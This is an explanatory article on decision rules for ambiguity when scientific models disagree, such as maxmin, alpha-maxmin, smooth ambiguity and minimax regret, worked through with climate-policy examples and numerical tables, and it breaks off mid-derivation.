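# Maxmin, alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity decision rules when scientific models disagree, in climate policy and AI risk

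## What is the problem when scientific models disagree about the odds?

Decision theory studies how people and institutions should choose when the results are uncertain. Its standard method needs a single probability for each possible outcome, which policymakers often don't have. Competent experts disagree about how likely different amounts of warming are, or how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and governments have to act before anyone can show which experts are right. Economists call this ambiguity, as distinct from risk, where the probabilities are known or agreed. Over the last half-century they have developed decision rules for ambiguity. Three of these, maxmin expected utility, alpha-maxmin and the smooth ambiguity model, keep the rival probabilities separate, whereas the standard method would merge them. The three rules differ mainly in how much weight they give to the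 models with the worst forecasts. Climate policy shows most clearly why someone would want such rules.

### Twenty estimates of one number

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, the economists Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) plotted twenty published probability distributions for it from studies dated 2001 to 2007. Some of the curves are far apart. Heal and Millner (2013) point out in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics* that a sensitivity below 1°C looks very unlikely and that most of the curves have much of their weight between 2 and 4.5°C. That was then the "likely" range of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Much of the disagreement is in the upper tails, over the chance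 of very strong warming, where the data constrain the estimates least.

The spread has several causes. To estimate sensitivity, researchers usually run a climate model many times with different settings, score each run, and turn the scores into a distribution. Some groups count all runs as equally likely, others ask experts which settings are plausible, and most later studies score each run by how well it fits past climate. Some of these studies use thermometer records, some use the cooling after volcanic eruptions, and some use traces of ancient climates. Even if all groups used the same data and scoring scheme, their estimates would still differ considerably, because they represent clouds and other poorly understood processes in different ways. Researchers can't settle the question with a controlled experiment on the whole planet.

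Climate sensitivity matters to policymakers because warming does harm, and the size of that harm is also disputed. A damage function is a formula that turns a rise in temperature into an economic loss. Berger and Marinacci (2017), in *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics*, compare three such functions that an earlier team fitted to the same published estimates. At 2°C of warming, the three give average losses between 0.5 and 1 percent of world output. At 5°C they give 7, 14 and 31 percent, and the function with the smallest loss at 2°C has the largest at 5°C. The data are not enough to determine which function is right, since the underlying studies mostly cover warming of 1 to 3°C.

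Economists combine a simplified climate model, a model of economic growth, the costs of cutting emissions and a damage function in an integrated assessment model. The best-known examples are DICE, FUND and PAGE. One of their main outputs is the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, which governments use to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. Estimates of it vary enormously. *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2017) quotes the economist Robert Pindyck, who compares William Nordhaus's estimate of about $20 or less with Nicholas Stern's of above $200. Pindyck attributes the gap largely to the discount rate, which determines how much a loss to later generations counts today. That disagreement is mostly about values, so a rule for handling rival probabilities will not settle it.

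### Expected utility and Savage's theorem

Some vocabulary is needed to say what the standard method does with such a case. A *policy* is whatever the decision-maker controls, such as a cap on emissions. A *state* is a feature of the world outside anyone's control, such as a high or a low climate sensitivity. The policy and the state together produce an *outcome*, and the *utility* of an outcome is a number for how good it is. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by the probability of its state. In symbols, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, with u for utility and P for probability:

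EU(policy) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the policy in that state)

Suppose that a strict cap on emissions has a utility of 70 whatever the climate sensitivity is, while a loose cap has a utility of 100 if sensitivity is low and 0 if it is high. An expert who puts the chance of high sensitivity at 20 percent calculates an expected utility of 80 for the loose cap and should recommend it. An expert who puts the chance at 40 percent calculates 60 and should recommend the strict cap. Experts can therefore give opposite advice because they disagree about the odds, even if they agree on what each policy would lead to and how to value the outcomes.

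In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Savage (1972) gave an account of which probability a policymaker should use that requires no agreed frequencies. He laid down axioms for a person's preferences among acts and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them ranks acts as if by expected utility, with one probability function and one utility function (the latter fixed except for its zero point and unit). Probability in this theory is a degree of belief, which an observer can infer from the bets a person would take. A policymaker whose preferences satisfy the axioms therefore has, in effect, a single probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, however much the experts differ.

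The most important of Savage's axioms is the sure-thing principle. He introduced it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and wonders whether the next election matters. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat was, so he should buy without knowing. Formally, if two acts have the same outcome in some event, that shared outcome should not affect the choice between them. Savage meant his axioms mainly as a norm, a means to "police my own decisions for consistency". But as Millner and colleagues recall, he thought the theory fit for "small worlds", in which a person can imagine every contingency in advance. It is very doubtful that the climate of the next two centuries is a small world.

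### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Daniel Ellsberg, 1961) describes a choice in which many people break the sure-thing principle and do not regret it. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the subject doesn't know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the subject chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

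| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Subjects very commonly prefer I to II and IV to III. No probabilities fit these preferences. Let r, b and y be the subject's probabilities for red, black and yellow, and give $100 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0. The expected utilities of the four bets are then r, b, r + y and b + y. Preferring I to II requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r and contradicts the first requirement. Suspicion that the urn holds few black balls does not explain the preferences, because it is a reason to choose I over II but also III over IV. Changing the prize does not remove the contradiction either, as long as the subject prefers winning to losing.

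The yellow column shows the clash with the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100. Without that column, the second pair of bets is the same as the first, so a person who chooses I ought to choose III.

People prefer bets I and IV because they know the odds. Bet I has exactly a one-third chance of winning, while the chance for II could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. Bet IV has exactly a two-thirds chance, while the chance for III could be anywhere from one third to one. The subjects seemed to dislike a quality of the information that Ellsberg called ambiguity, which depends on the information's amount, type, reliability and "unanimity".

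Ellsberg's evidence was informal: he put such questions to colleagues and seminar audiences. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, both later Nobel laureates in economics, kept to the axioms. A minority preferred the unknown odds, which also violates the axioms. But a number of people who had thought the matter through, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, wanted to keep their choices even though they violated the theory. The algebra shows that no single probability distribution can describe those choices, but whether people were right to stand by them is a separate and long-running dispute.

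Ellsberg's own paper links the urn experiment to disagreement among experts. A subject at the urn faces a set of possible distributions, one for each number of black balls from 0 to 60. She can weigh them and arrive at a composite, perhaps one third for each colour, and still ask how firm a basis for action it is. Ellsberg thought it could be a weak one even where information is plentiful, if opinion and evidence conflict, and he named wide differences between individuals' expectations as one sign of ambiguity. Climate sensitivity fits this description well, since researchers have a great deal of data on it and still publish different probability curves. In the abstract of the RAND Corporation version, Ellsberg says that many people respond to ambiguity by acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates imply, without actually expecting the worst.

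### Three layers of uncertainty

The urn is simpler than the climate in one important respect. A subject can list every possible mixture of balls and be sure that the true one is on the list. Berger and Marinacci therefore divide uncertainty into three layers, and an example of theirs makes the division concrete. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total amount of carbon that humanity has emitted, so they write

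T = θE + ε

where T is the warming, E is cumulative emissions in trillions of tonnes of carbon, θ is the warming per trillion tonnes, and ε collects random shocks and measurement error. Eleven models that simulate the climate and the carbon cycle together give values of θ from 1.0 to 2.1°C.

A model here is a description of the world that gives a probability distribution over outcomes for each policy. Even if the policymaker takes one value of θ as given, ε leaves the temperature uncertain. This uncertainty within a model is called risk. Uncertainty between models, about which θ is right, is called ambiguity. Misspecification is the possibility that no model on the list is right, for instance because warming stops rising in proportion to emissions at levels nobody has observed. Berger and Marinacci leave misspecification out of their calculations and remark that it would only magnify the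 difficulties. Most applied work with these rules also leaves it out, treating the list of models as complete.

The line between risk and ambiguity is less sharp than the equation implies. The planet has one climate sensitivity, which is not the result of a random draw. A published distribution for it expresses one research group's ignorance, which the group could have presented as a family of rival models instead. The analyst therefore chooses to call the spread within each curve risk and the differences between the curves ambiguity, though this choice is natural when each curve comes from a separate team with its own methods.

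### Average the models, or choose the best?

Millner and colleagues mention two standard responses to a chart like theirs. A Bayesian policymaker averages the distributions, giving each model m a second-order weight p_m, the probability that m is the right one. The other response, which they attribute to scientists, is to object that the estimates cannot all be equally good and to use the best one.

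Choosing the best model is hard to defend because no climate model is generally accepted. A policymaker who picks one probability curve out of twenty also discards any information in the others about the chance of extreme warming.

The case for averaging is much stronger. Averaging follows from Savage's axioms, which most people find persuasive until they meet a case like Ellsberg's. It also lets extreme models affect the result. If one model in twenty puts the chance of some disaster at 21 percent and the rest put it at 1 percent, the equal-weight average is 2 percent, twice what nearly all of the models imply. Averaging can also work very well in practice. Heal and Millner cite Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight, which weighted many election polls by their past accuracy and obtained a better forecast than any individual poll.

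They doubt that climate economics can repeat this success. Poll-watchers can use past elections to set the weights. Climate models share data, equations and physical principles, so twenty curves amount to fewer than twenty independent estimates, and nobody can measure the overlap objectively. Damage functions are even harder to weight, because the world has warmed too little since the industrial revolution for the effect on economic growth to stand out. A Bayesian can fairly reply that Savage never required objective weights and that considered judgement is enough. The smooth ambiguity model also needs second-order weights, so the difficulty of finding them is no reason to prefer it to averaging.

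The other objection would hold even if everyone agreed on the weights. Take the two caps again, and let the policymaker give equal weight to the expert who says 20 percent and the expert who says 40. The averaged chance of high sensitivity is 30 percent, and the loose cap has an expected utility of 70, exactly level with the strict cap. This is no accident of the numbers, because the expected utility under an averaged distribution always equals the average of the models' own expected utilities:

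EU(average) = Σ p_m × EU_m

But the strict cap scores 70 with both experts, while the loose cap scores 80 with one and 60 with the other. The average hides this difference. Millner and colleagues treat the spread between the distributions as information about how little anyone knows, and hold that no single distribution can represent the beliefs of a decision-maker who perceives and dislikes that spread, as Ellsberg's subjects did.

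The Bayesian would reply that, whichever kind of evidence is behind the 30 percent, the loose cap leads to the good outcome with probability 0.7 and the bad one with probability 0.3, and that people will be affected by the outcome, not by the experts' disagreement. Bayesians and their critics disagree about whether the quality of the evidence behind a probability should influence a choice in addition to the probability itself.

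Millner and colleagues suggest calculating with both expected utility, which averages the models' odds, and a more general rule that includes expected utility as a special case. If the two recommend nearly the same emissions, averaging is a harmless simplification, but if they differ, the policymaker has to decide whether the spread among the models should count.

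## How do the three decision rules work?

A policymaker who thinks that the spread between models should count still has to decide how much it counts, and on this the three rules differ. A small example brings the differences out. A government can do nothing about a hazard, take moderate action or take strict action. It has two models, a mild one (A) and a severe one (B), with these expected utilities:

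| Policy | Model A (mild) | Model B (severe) | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Moderate action | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Strict action | 70 | 65 | 67.5 |

These numbers already include the risk within each model, so the gap between the two columns is due entirely to ambiguity. With equal weights, moderate action is best. If the government gives model B a weight of w and model A a weight of 1 − w, doing nothing scores 100 − 80w, moderate action 90 − 30w and strict action 70 − 5w. Doing nothing is best when w is below 0.2, moderate action when w is between 0.2 and 0.8, and strict action when w is above 0.8.

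A government could prefer one policy to another only if every model gives the first a higher expected utility. Berger and Marinacci call this unanimity. It requires no weights on the models, but it leaves every pair of policies in the table unranked, because less action is always better under model A and always worse under model B. The government still has to do something, and Berger and Marinacci remark that the default in climate policy has typically been to wait and see. Each of the rules below always produces a ranking.

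### Maxmin expected utility

Maxmin expected utility scores a policy by its lowest expected utility over a set C of priors:

V(policy) = min over P in C of EU_P(policy)

If the set contains both models, the scores are 20, 60 and 65, and the government takes strict action. Strict action yields 5 points more than moderate action if model B is right and 20 fewer if model A is right, but the 20-point loss doesn't affect the choice.

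The statistician Abraham Wald recommended a rule of this kind in 1950, for problems in which a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in a journal in 1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences, much as Savage had derived expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern mixtures of acts. In a half-and-half mixture of two acts, a fair coin toss after the state is known determines which act's outcome the person receives. Expected utility requires *independence*, which means that if someone prefers act f to act g, mixing both with any third act in the same proportion doesn't change the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same outcome in every state, and call the weaker axiom *certainty-independence*.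 They add *uncertainty aversion*, which means that if someone is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows why someone might accept these axioms and reject full independence. Suppose a subject is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. Either bet might have no chance of winning, but if a fair coin toss after the draw decides which of the two colours wins, the chance is exactly one third, whatever the urn holds. The subject may well prefer this mixture to both bets because it is a hedge, but full independence rules out that preference. Mixing a bet with a constant act provides no hedge, so the preference is consistent with the weaker independence axiom.

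Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy these two axioms, along with standard conditions such as completeness, transitivity and continuity, if and only if the maxmin formula reproduces those preferences for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probability distributions. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. A convex set includes all mixtures of its members. Adding the mixtures of models A and B doesn't change any of the scores, because an average of two numbers is never below the lower one.

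The set can also be smaller than that, which is why Berger and Marinacci warn against confusing maxmin with Wald's rule. Wald's rule takes the minimum over the models themselves, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's takes it over the weightings of the models that the policymaker entertains, so how extreme maxmin is depends on which weightings are in the set. A government that is sure model B deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.6 scores the three policies at 52, 72 and 67, and takes moderate action. It would switch to strict action only if its upper limit rose above 0.8.

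### Alpha-maxmin

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighing the worst case against the best, for choices made in complete ignorance of the odds. With a set of priors, the rule becomes

V(policy) = α × (lowest EU) + (1 − α) × (highest EU)

With an α of 1, the rule is maxmin, and with an α of 0, it ranks actions only by their best case. In the example, doing nothing scores 100 − 80α, moderate action scores 90 − 30α, and strict action scores 70 − 5α. The government therefore does nothing if α is below 0.2, takes moderate action if α is between 0.2 and 0.8, and takes strict action if α is above 0.8.

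These are the same expressions as for averaging with a weight w on model B, because model B is the worse one for all three policies. An observer could not tell this government from one that averages using pessimistic probabilities. The two rules differ only on a policy that does worse under model A. Suppose the government could run a crash programme with an expected utility of 0 under model A and 100 under model B. A government that averages with a weight of 0.8 on model B scores the programme at 80 and chooses it. With an α of 0.8, the score is 20, because the 0.8 weight now falls on model A, and the government rejects it. No single probability fits both this rejection and the government's scores for the other policies, just as no single probability fits the usual choices at Ellsberg's urn.

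Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, gave a set of axioms for alpha-maxmin. In their terms, a person unambiguously prefers one act to another when mixing both with a third act can never reverse the ranking. A set of probabilities represents this preference. One act is unambiguously better than another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. They interpret the set as the ambiguity that the person perceives. Alpha-maxmin also assumes that only the worst and best expected utilities matter. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, describe these two values as "sufficient statistics" for the decision-maker. This is a strong assumption for a chart of twenty climate-sensitivity curves. If two policies have the same worst and best expected utilities,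 they get the same score, even if one turns out badly under only one curve and the other turns out badly under nineteen.

The axioms also have a technical weakness. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2009) showed in *The α-MEU model* that when the number of states is finite, alpha-maxmin preferences satisfy them only if α is 0 or 1. Intermediate values are possible with a continuum of states. The two-model example suggests why the finite case is restrictive. Alpha-maxmin with an α of 0.8 and all weightings of the two models allowed gives every policy the same score as plain maxmin with model B's weight limited to between 0.2 and 0.8. Both give moderate action 66 and the crash programme 20. An observer therefore cannot tell from the government's choices whether it perceives a lot of ambiguity and dislikes it moderately, or perceives less and considers only the worst case. Hartmann (2021) treats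 this multiplicity of interpretations as inherent in the model.

Bardier and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a decision-maker who ranks one act above another only if its lowest and highest expected utilities are both at least as high as the other's. The ranges for the three policies are 20 to 100, 60 to 90 and 65 to 70, so this criterion ranks none of them above another. Alpha-maxmin then ranks the pairs that the criterion leaves unranked, and if there are any such pairs, the preferences determine a unique α. If an analyst instead takes the set from published models, α still has a definite meaning, but the analyst has assumed the set rather than inferred it from anyone's choices.

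### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let every model influence the score. The policymaker calculates a policy's expected utility under each model, passes the results through an increasing function φ, and averages them with the second-order weights:

V(policy) = Σ p_m × φ(EU_m)

If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, losing 10 points of expected utility in a bad model lowers a policy's score by more than gaining 10 points in a good model raises it. A policy therefore scores lower if its expected utility varies between models. Concave utility of money makes people turn down fair bets for the same reason.

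Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three axioms. First, the person maximises expected utility when choosing among lotteries with known odds, which yields the utility function u. Second, the person does the same when betting on which model is right. These bets, called second-order acts, yield the weights p_m and another utility function, v. The third axiom, which sets the theory apart, connects the two kinds of choice. It requires the person to value a policy like a bet on the models that pays, under each model, the sure amount that would be just as good as the policy if that model were right. The function φ measures how much more curved v is than u (formally, φ = v∘u⁻¹). A concave φ means that the person is more averse to uncertainty about which model is right than to uncertainty with known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks there is a 20 percent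 chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but considers this figure far less solid than a 20 percent chance in a lottery and so treats it more cautiously.

If φ is a straight line, the decision maker is neutral towards ambiguity, and the formula reduces to Σ p_m × EU_m, which is expected utility under the averaged distribution.

To see the other extreme, take φ(U) = −exp(−θU), where θ now measures ambiguity aversion and has nothing to do with warming per tonne of carbon. Apart from the straight line, only exponential functions of this kind have the property that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes a ranking. The scores are easier to read after conversion into the sure utility S that would be just as good as the policy:

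S = −(1/θ) × ln Σ p_m exp(−θ EU_m)

With equal weights on the two models, the results are:

| θ | Do nothing | Moderate action | Strict action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 0.01 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 67.5 |
| 0.05 | 33.5 | 69.8 | 67.3 |
| 0.1 | 26.9 | 66.4 | 67.2 |
| 1 | 20.7 | 60.7 | 65.7 |
| No limit (maxmin) | 20 | 60 | 65 |

Strict action overtakes moderate action when θ passes about 0.086. A short calculation shows why the last row is maxmin. Let L be the policy's lowest expected utility, and take exp(−θL) out of the sum:

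S = L − (1/θ) × ln Σ p_m exp(−θ(EU_m − L))

The remaining sum is at most 1 and at least the weight of the worst model. S therefore exceeds L by no more than ln(1/p_worst)/θ, which shrinks to zero as θ grows. This holds for any positive weight, so in the limit a severe model with a weight of one in a thousand determines the choice as completely as one with a weight of one half.

The threshold of 0.086 depends on the utility scale, and would be 0.0086 if the same utilities ran from 0 to 1,000. A later section discusses how large θ should be in public decisions. The exponential form is convenient but probably describes people poorly. Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, cites an experiment by Baillon and Placido that rejected constant ambiguity aversion and found substantial evidence that people become less ambiguity-averse as they become better off overall.

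Klibanoff and colleagues think the main advantage of their rule over maxmin is that it separates beliefs from tastes. If one government uses a wider set of priors than another, it may know less or it may dislike ambiguity more, and an analyst can't tell which from the maxmin formula. The analyst can stipulate that the set reflects only information, but then every government in the analysis has the same extreme attitude to ambiguity. In the smooth model, the weights p_m represent beliefs and φ represents the attitude to ambiguity, so the analyst can raise θ without changing the beliefs, as in the table.

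### Ambiguity-adjusted weights

The smooth rule resembles averaging with altered weights, and Millner and colleagues derive those weights for a government that can choose any level of action a. At the best level, a small change in a leaves the score unchanged, so the derivative of the score is zero:

Σ p_m × φ′(EU_m) × dEU_m/da = 0

The slope φ′ comes in through the chain rule. Dividing by the sum of all the terms p_n φ′(EU_n) makes the coefficients add up to one and gives the ambiguity-adjusted weights:

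p̂_m = p_m φ′(EU_m) / Σ p_n φ′(EU_n)

The condition is now Σ p̂_m × dEU_m/da = 0, the same as for someone averaging the models with weights p̂_m. A concave function is steepest where its argument is low, so models with low expected utility gain weight, and they gain more as ambiguity aversion increases. More aversion does not necessarily lead to more action, because extra action may not help in the models that gain weight.

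For the exponential φ, the slope is proportional to exp(−θU). With θ at 0.05 and equal second-order weights, model B's adjusted weight under moderate action is

exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−4.5)) ≈ 0.82

The adjusted weight on model B would be 0.98 under doing nothing but only 0.56 under strict action, where the models nearly agree. Because the adjusted weights vary with the policy, they are not anyone's beliefs, and treating them as beliefs can produce the wrong answer. For example, averaging with a fixed weight of 0.82 on model B puts strict action ahead of moderate action, by 65.9 to 65.5, but the smooth rule with a θ of 0.05 puts moderate action ahead, by 69.8 to 67.3. The fixed weight gets the ranking wrong because 0.82 is right for small changes around moderate action, and switching to strict action is a large change.

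Another way of writing the exponential rule shows what the fixed weight leaves out. Berger and Marinacci point out that the rule is equivalent to the "multiplier" criterion of the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent:

S = min over weights q of [ Σ q_m × EU_m + (1/θ) × Σ q_m ln(q_m / p_m) ]

The last sum, the relative entropy, measures how far the weights q are from the original weights p. The adjusted weights give the minimum. For moderate action, the expected utility at those weights is 65.47 and the entropy term adds 4.36, for a total of 69.83. As θ grows, the entropy term carries less weight and the minimizing weights shift toward the worst model.

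### Minimax regret

Savage also put forward a rule that compares each policy with what the government could have had. The regret of a policy under a model is its shortfall from the best policy under that model, and the government picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

choose a to minimise max over m of [ max over b of EU_m(b) − EU_m(a) ]

If model A is right, the best policy is to do nothing, and the regrets from doing nothing, moderate action and strict action are 0, 10 and 30. If model B is right, strict action is best, and the regrets are 45, 5 and 0. The largest regret for each policy is therefore 45, 10 and 30, so the government takes moderate action, which has the smallest. Like maxmin over the two models, minimax regret needs no weights, but unlike maxmin, it takes account of the 20 points that strict action loses relative to moderate action under model A.

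Its weakness is that a policy's score depends on the other options available. Adding the crash programme, which yields 0 under model A and 100 under model B, raises the best result under model B to 100. The largest regrets become 80 for doing nothing, 40 for moderate action, 35 for strict action and 100 for the crash programme. The government therefore switches from moderate to strict action because of an option that it doesn't take. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Berger and Marinacci leave the rule out of their comparison because of it. Someone who regards a missed opportunity as a real loss may not find the switch absurd, but in public policy it would give every interested party a motive to fight over which options are listed.

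### Decisions over time

Climate policy is a series of decisions, and later governments will know more than present ones. A government that applies one of these rules to the whole future at once may make a plan that it will later want to abandon, which critics count against ambiguity aversion itself. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2009), in *Recursive Smooth Ambiguity Preferences*, avoid this by building up the value of a plan one period at a time:

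V_t = u_t + β × φ⁻¹( Σ p_m,t × φ(E_m[V_t+1]) )

The value of a plan at time t is that period's utility, u_t, plus the value of what follows multiplied by the discount factor β. To evaluate what follows, the government takes each model's expectation of next period's value, applies the smooth rule to these expectations, and converts the result back into utility with the inverse function φ⁻¹. After each period it updates the weights p_m by Bayes' rule. Because it works backwards from the last period, its current plan accounts for how it will choose later.

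Without the recursive construction, consistency over time is hard to achieve. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) studied when smooth ambiguity preferences can meet two requirements: that people carry out their earlier plans, and that they disregard events that could have happened but did not. They found that both can be met in fewer cases than one might expect. Their condition is similar in spirit to rectangularity, which Epstein and Schneider introduced for maxmin in 2003. Rectangularity requires the set of priors to contain every combination of one member's forecast for the next step with another member's forecasts for later steps. If the members are experts' models, the set must include hybrid forecasts that no expert has made.

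The effect of ambiguity depends heavily on how long it lasts. Millner and colleagues bound the effect on climate policy by calculating two extreme cases, one in which the ambiguity resolves completely after one period and one in which it persists unchanged for ever. In the worked example, suppose moderate action yields its utility in two equal instalments, 45 and 45 under model A and 30 and 30 under model B, with no discounting and with θ at 0.05. If the government will find out which model is right after the first period, it faces a single uncertainty, between totals of 90 and 60, and the plan is worth 69.8, as before. If it never learns anything, it faces an uncertainty between 45 and 30 in each period, so each instalment is worth 36.1 and the plan is worth 72.3.

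Persistent ambiguity is less harmful in this case because the recursive formula with fixed weights treats each period's model almost like a fresh draw, so the government never faces the prospect of learning that it is stuck with model B for good. That assumption is artificial for a physical constant such as climate sensitivity. Evidence about climate sensitivity arrives slowly, so the real situation lies between the two cases. Climate damage also builds up from one period to the next, unlike the instalments in the example, so the comparison could come out differently in a full climate model.

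### When the priors are the experts' models

Models A and B were given in the example, and Berger and Marinacci also take the set of models as given in their climate application. The axioms instead start from a person's choices and end with a set of priors that reproduces those choices. The theorems don't guarantee that this set will match what scientists have published, so each theory needs extra assumptions before an analyst can put experts' models into it.

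Gilboa and Schmeidler allow two readings of the set of probability distributions used in maxmin. It can represent the decision-maker's own beliefs, with several priors where Savage had one, or it can list the possible distributions in a statistical problem, as in Wald's work. The experts' models fit the second reading directly. They fit the first only if the government chooses as though any of the models, or any mixture of them, might be right, nothing outside that range could be, and the worst of them should determine the choice. If the government quietly discounts one camp's models, its set is smaller than the published one. The same holds for alpha-maxmin, where it may also be impossible to tell from the government's choices whether it has a smaller set or a lower α.

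The smooth model comes closer to describing disagreement among experts. Klibanoff and colleagues note that the bets in their second axiom can be about an event such as "Expert A is the best informed" instead of abstract probability distributions. The government must then be willing to bet on which expert is best informed, and it must adopt A's probabilities unchanged if it learns that A is. It must also assume that exactly one expert is right. That assumption fits badly when two climate teams share data and equations, or when every expert is wrong.

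The economist Larry Epstein objected in 2010 that bets on which scientific model is right are a weak foundation for the smooth ambiguity rule. One of his points, as *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) explains, is that the theory assumes ordinary expected utility for these bets, although one would expect aversion to ambiguity to be strongest there. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012) that their rule handles Epstein's thought experiments naturally and that the experiments pose no challenge to its foundations.

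Denti and Pomatto do without such bets. They start from preferences over ordinary acts and ask when these reveal the set of models, the weights and φ. They require the set to be *identifiable*, meaning that some observation would show, with probability one, which model is right. For Ellsberg's urn, that observation could be a count of the balls. Their main axiom uses the events for which the person's choices obey Savage's sure-thing principle. If the person ranks one act above another conditional on every such event, the ranking must stay the same when both acts are mixed with any third act. These events carry exactly the information that would settle which model is right. The preferences then determine the set of models and the weights uniquely, except when φ is a straight line. In that case a government is ambiguity-neutral and its choices reveal only its averaged probability, so any collection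 of models with the same average would explain them equally well.

Denti and Pomatto apply this to a policymaker who faces a new virus and a group of epidemiologists who disagree. In their account, a state of the world specifies whether an epidemic occurs and the values of factors such as the reproduction number and the infectious period. Each epidemiological model specifies which factors matter and gives the probability of an epidemic for each of their values. The policymaker's ambiguity is about what those factors would reveal. Choosing one such model as a guide is "a judgment call", and the policymaker may choose a different model from the analyst, so Denti and Pomatto want to infer the policymaker's choice from behaviour.

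Identifiability is a demanding condition. Ozbek explains that when the number of states is finite, no state can be possible under more than one model. Two experts who put the chance of high climate sensitivity at 20 and 40 percent don't meet this condition if the only states are "high" and "low", because both experts consider both states possible. Learning the true sensitivity would not show which expert was right. With repeated events, such as many draws from the same urn, long-run frequencies would show this, but the planet has only one climate sensitivity. The condition can still hold if the states also include a fact on which the experts' disagreement depends, such as how clouds respond to warming. It is easier to meet when models differ in a fixed physical quantity, like Berger and Marinacci's eleven values for the warming per trillion tonnes of carbon, because a long enough record of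 emissions and temperatures would in principle single out one value.

Most applied studies do not check any of this. They take published models as the priors, choose the weights and φ, and calculate. Their results are best read as showing what a government should do if it regards these models as the only candidates and has the assumed attitude to ambiguity. The axioms do not determine which models to include.

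## When does ambiguity aversion call for more action, and when for less?

Ambiguity aversion can favour either stricter or weaker policies. In the example above, strict action overtook moderate action as θ rose, but none of the three rules contains a preference for strict policies. The smooth rule penalises variation between models, and a strict policy can widen or narrow that variation.

Suppose that two models agree about the harm from a hazard and disagree only about what it costs to reduce it:

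| Policy | Cheap abatement | Costly abatement | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Moderate action | 80 | 45 | 62.5 |
| Strict action | 90 | 20 | 55 |

A government that averages across the models takes moderate action. Under maxmin it does nothing, because doing nothing is worth 50 whatever abatement costs. It also does nothing under alpha-maxmin once α exceeds about 0.86, and under the smooth rule with an exponential φ once θ exceeds about 0.137. Ambiguity aversion calls for less action here because the uncertainty is about the remedy.

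### The order of the models

Millner and colleagues proved a condition that separates the two cases, using two rankings of the models. The first ranks them by expected utility at a given level of abatement a, and the second by how much a little more abatement would add, which is the slope dEU_m/da. If the rankings run in opposite directions at every level of abatement, so that more abatement helps most in the models with the lowest welfare, greater ambiguity aversion raises the best level of abatement. If the rankings run in the same direction, greater ambiguity aversion lowers the best level. Both results require expected utility to be concave in a under every model, meaning that abatement has diminishing returns.

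The proof starts from the previous section's condition for the best level of abatement, that the terms p_m × φ′(EU_m) × dEU_m/da add up to zero. The weights p_m and φ′ are positive, so some of the slopes dEU_m/da must be positive and others negative. Making the government more ambiguity-averse means replacing φ with f(φ), where f is increasing and concave. By the chain rule, this multiplies each term by f′(φ(EU_m)), which is larger for models with lower expected utility. If those models have the positive slopes, the positive terms grow relative to the negative ones and the sum rises above zero, so a little more abatement would improve the score. Because of diminishing returns, the score has a single peak, so the new optimum has more abatement. If the models with high expected utility have the positive slopes, the same steps show that the new optimum has less abatement.

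Millner and colleagues warn that a given set of models may satisfy neither version of the condition, since both require that the models' expected-utility curves never cross. But the argument depends only on the ranking at the original optimum, so it still works when the curves cross elsewhere. In the previous section's example, strict action was worth 70 under the mild model and 65 under the severe one, while the crash programme was worth 0 and 100. If a government could choose any level of effort between the two, the curves would cross at some level, where the policy would be worth the same under both models. More aversion moves the government towards the crossing from either side, so a government already beyond it would cut back.

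Ambiguity aversion calls for more abatement when the models that give low welfare also give a high return to abatement. Whether this holds for climate policy is an empirical question, but Millner and colleagues think it likely that models with a lot of weight on high climate sensitivity give both.

### Two examples

In their first example, emissions have no effect on the climate under model 1. Under model 2 they do, and the damage is either high (d_H) or low (d_L). Abatement costs K(a) in utility and raises the probability π(a) that damage is low. With u₀ for the utility of today's climate, the expected utilities are

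EU₁ = u₀ − K(a)

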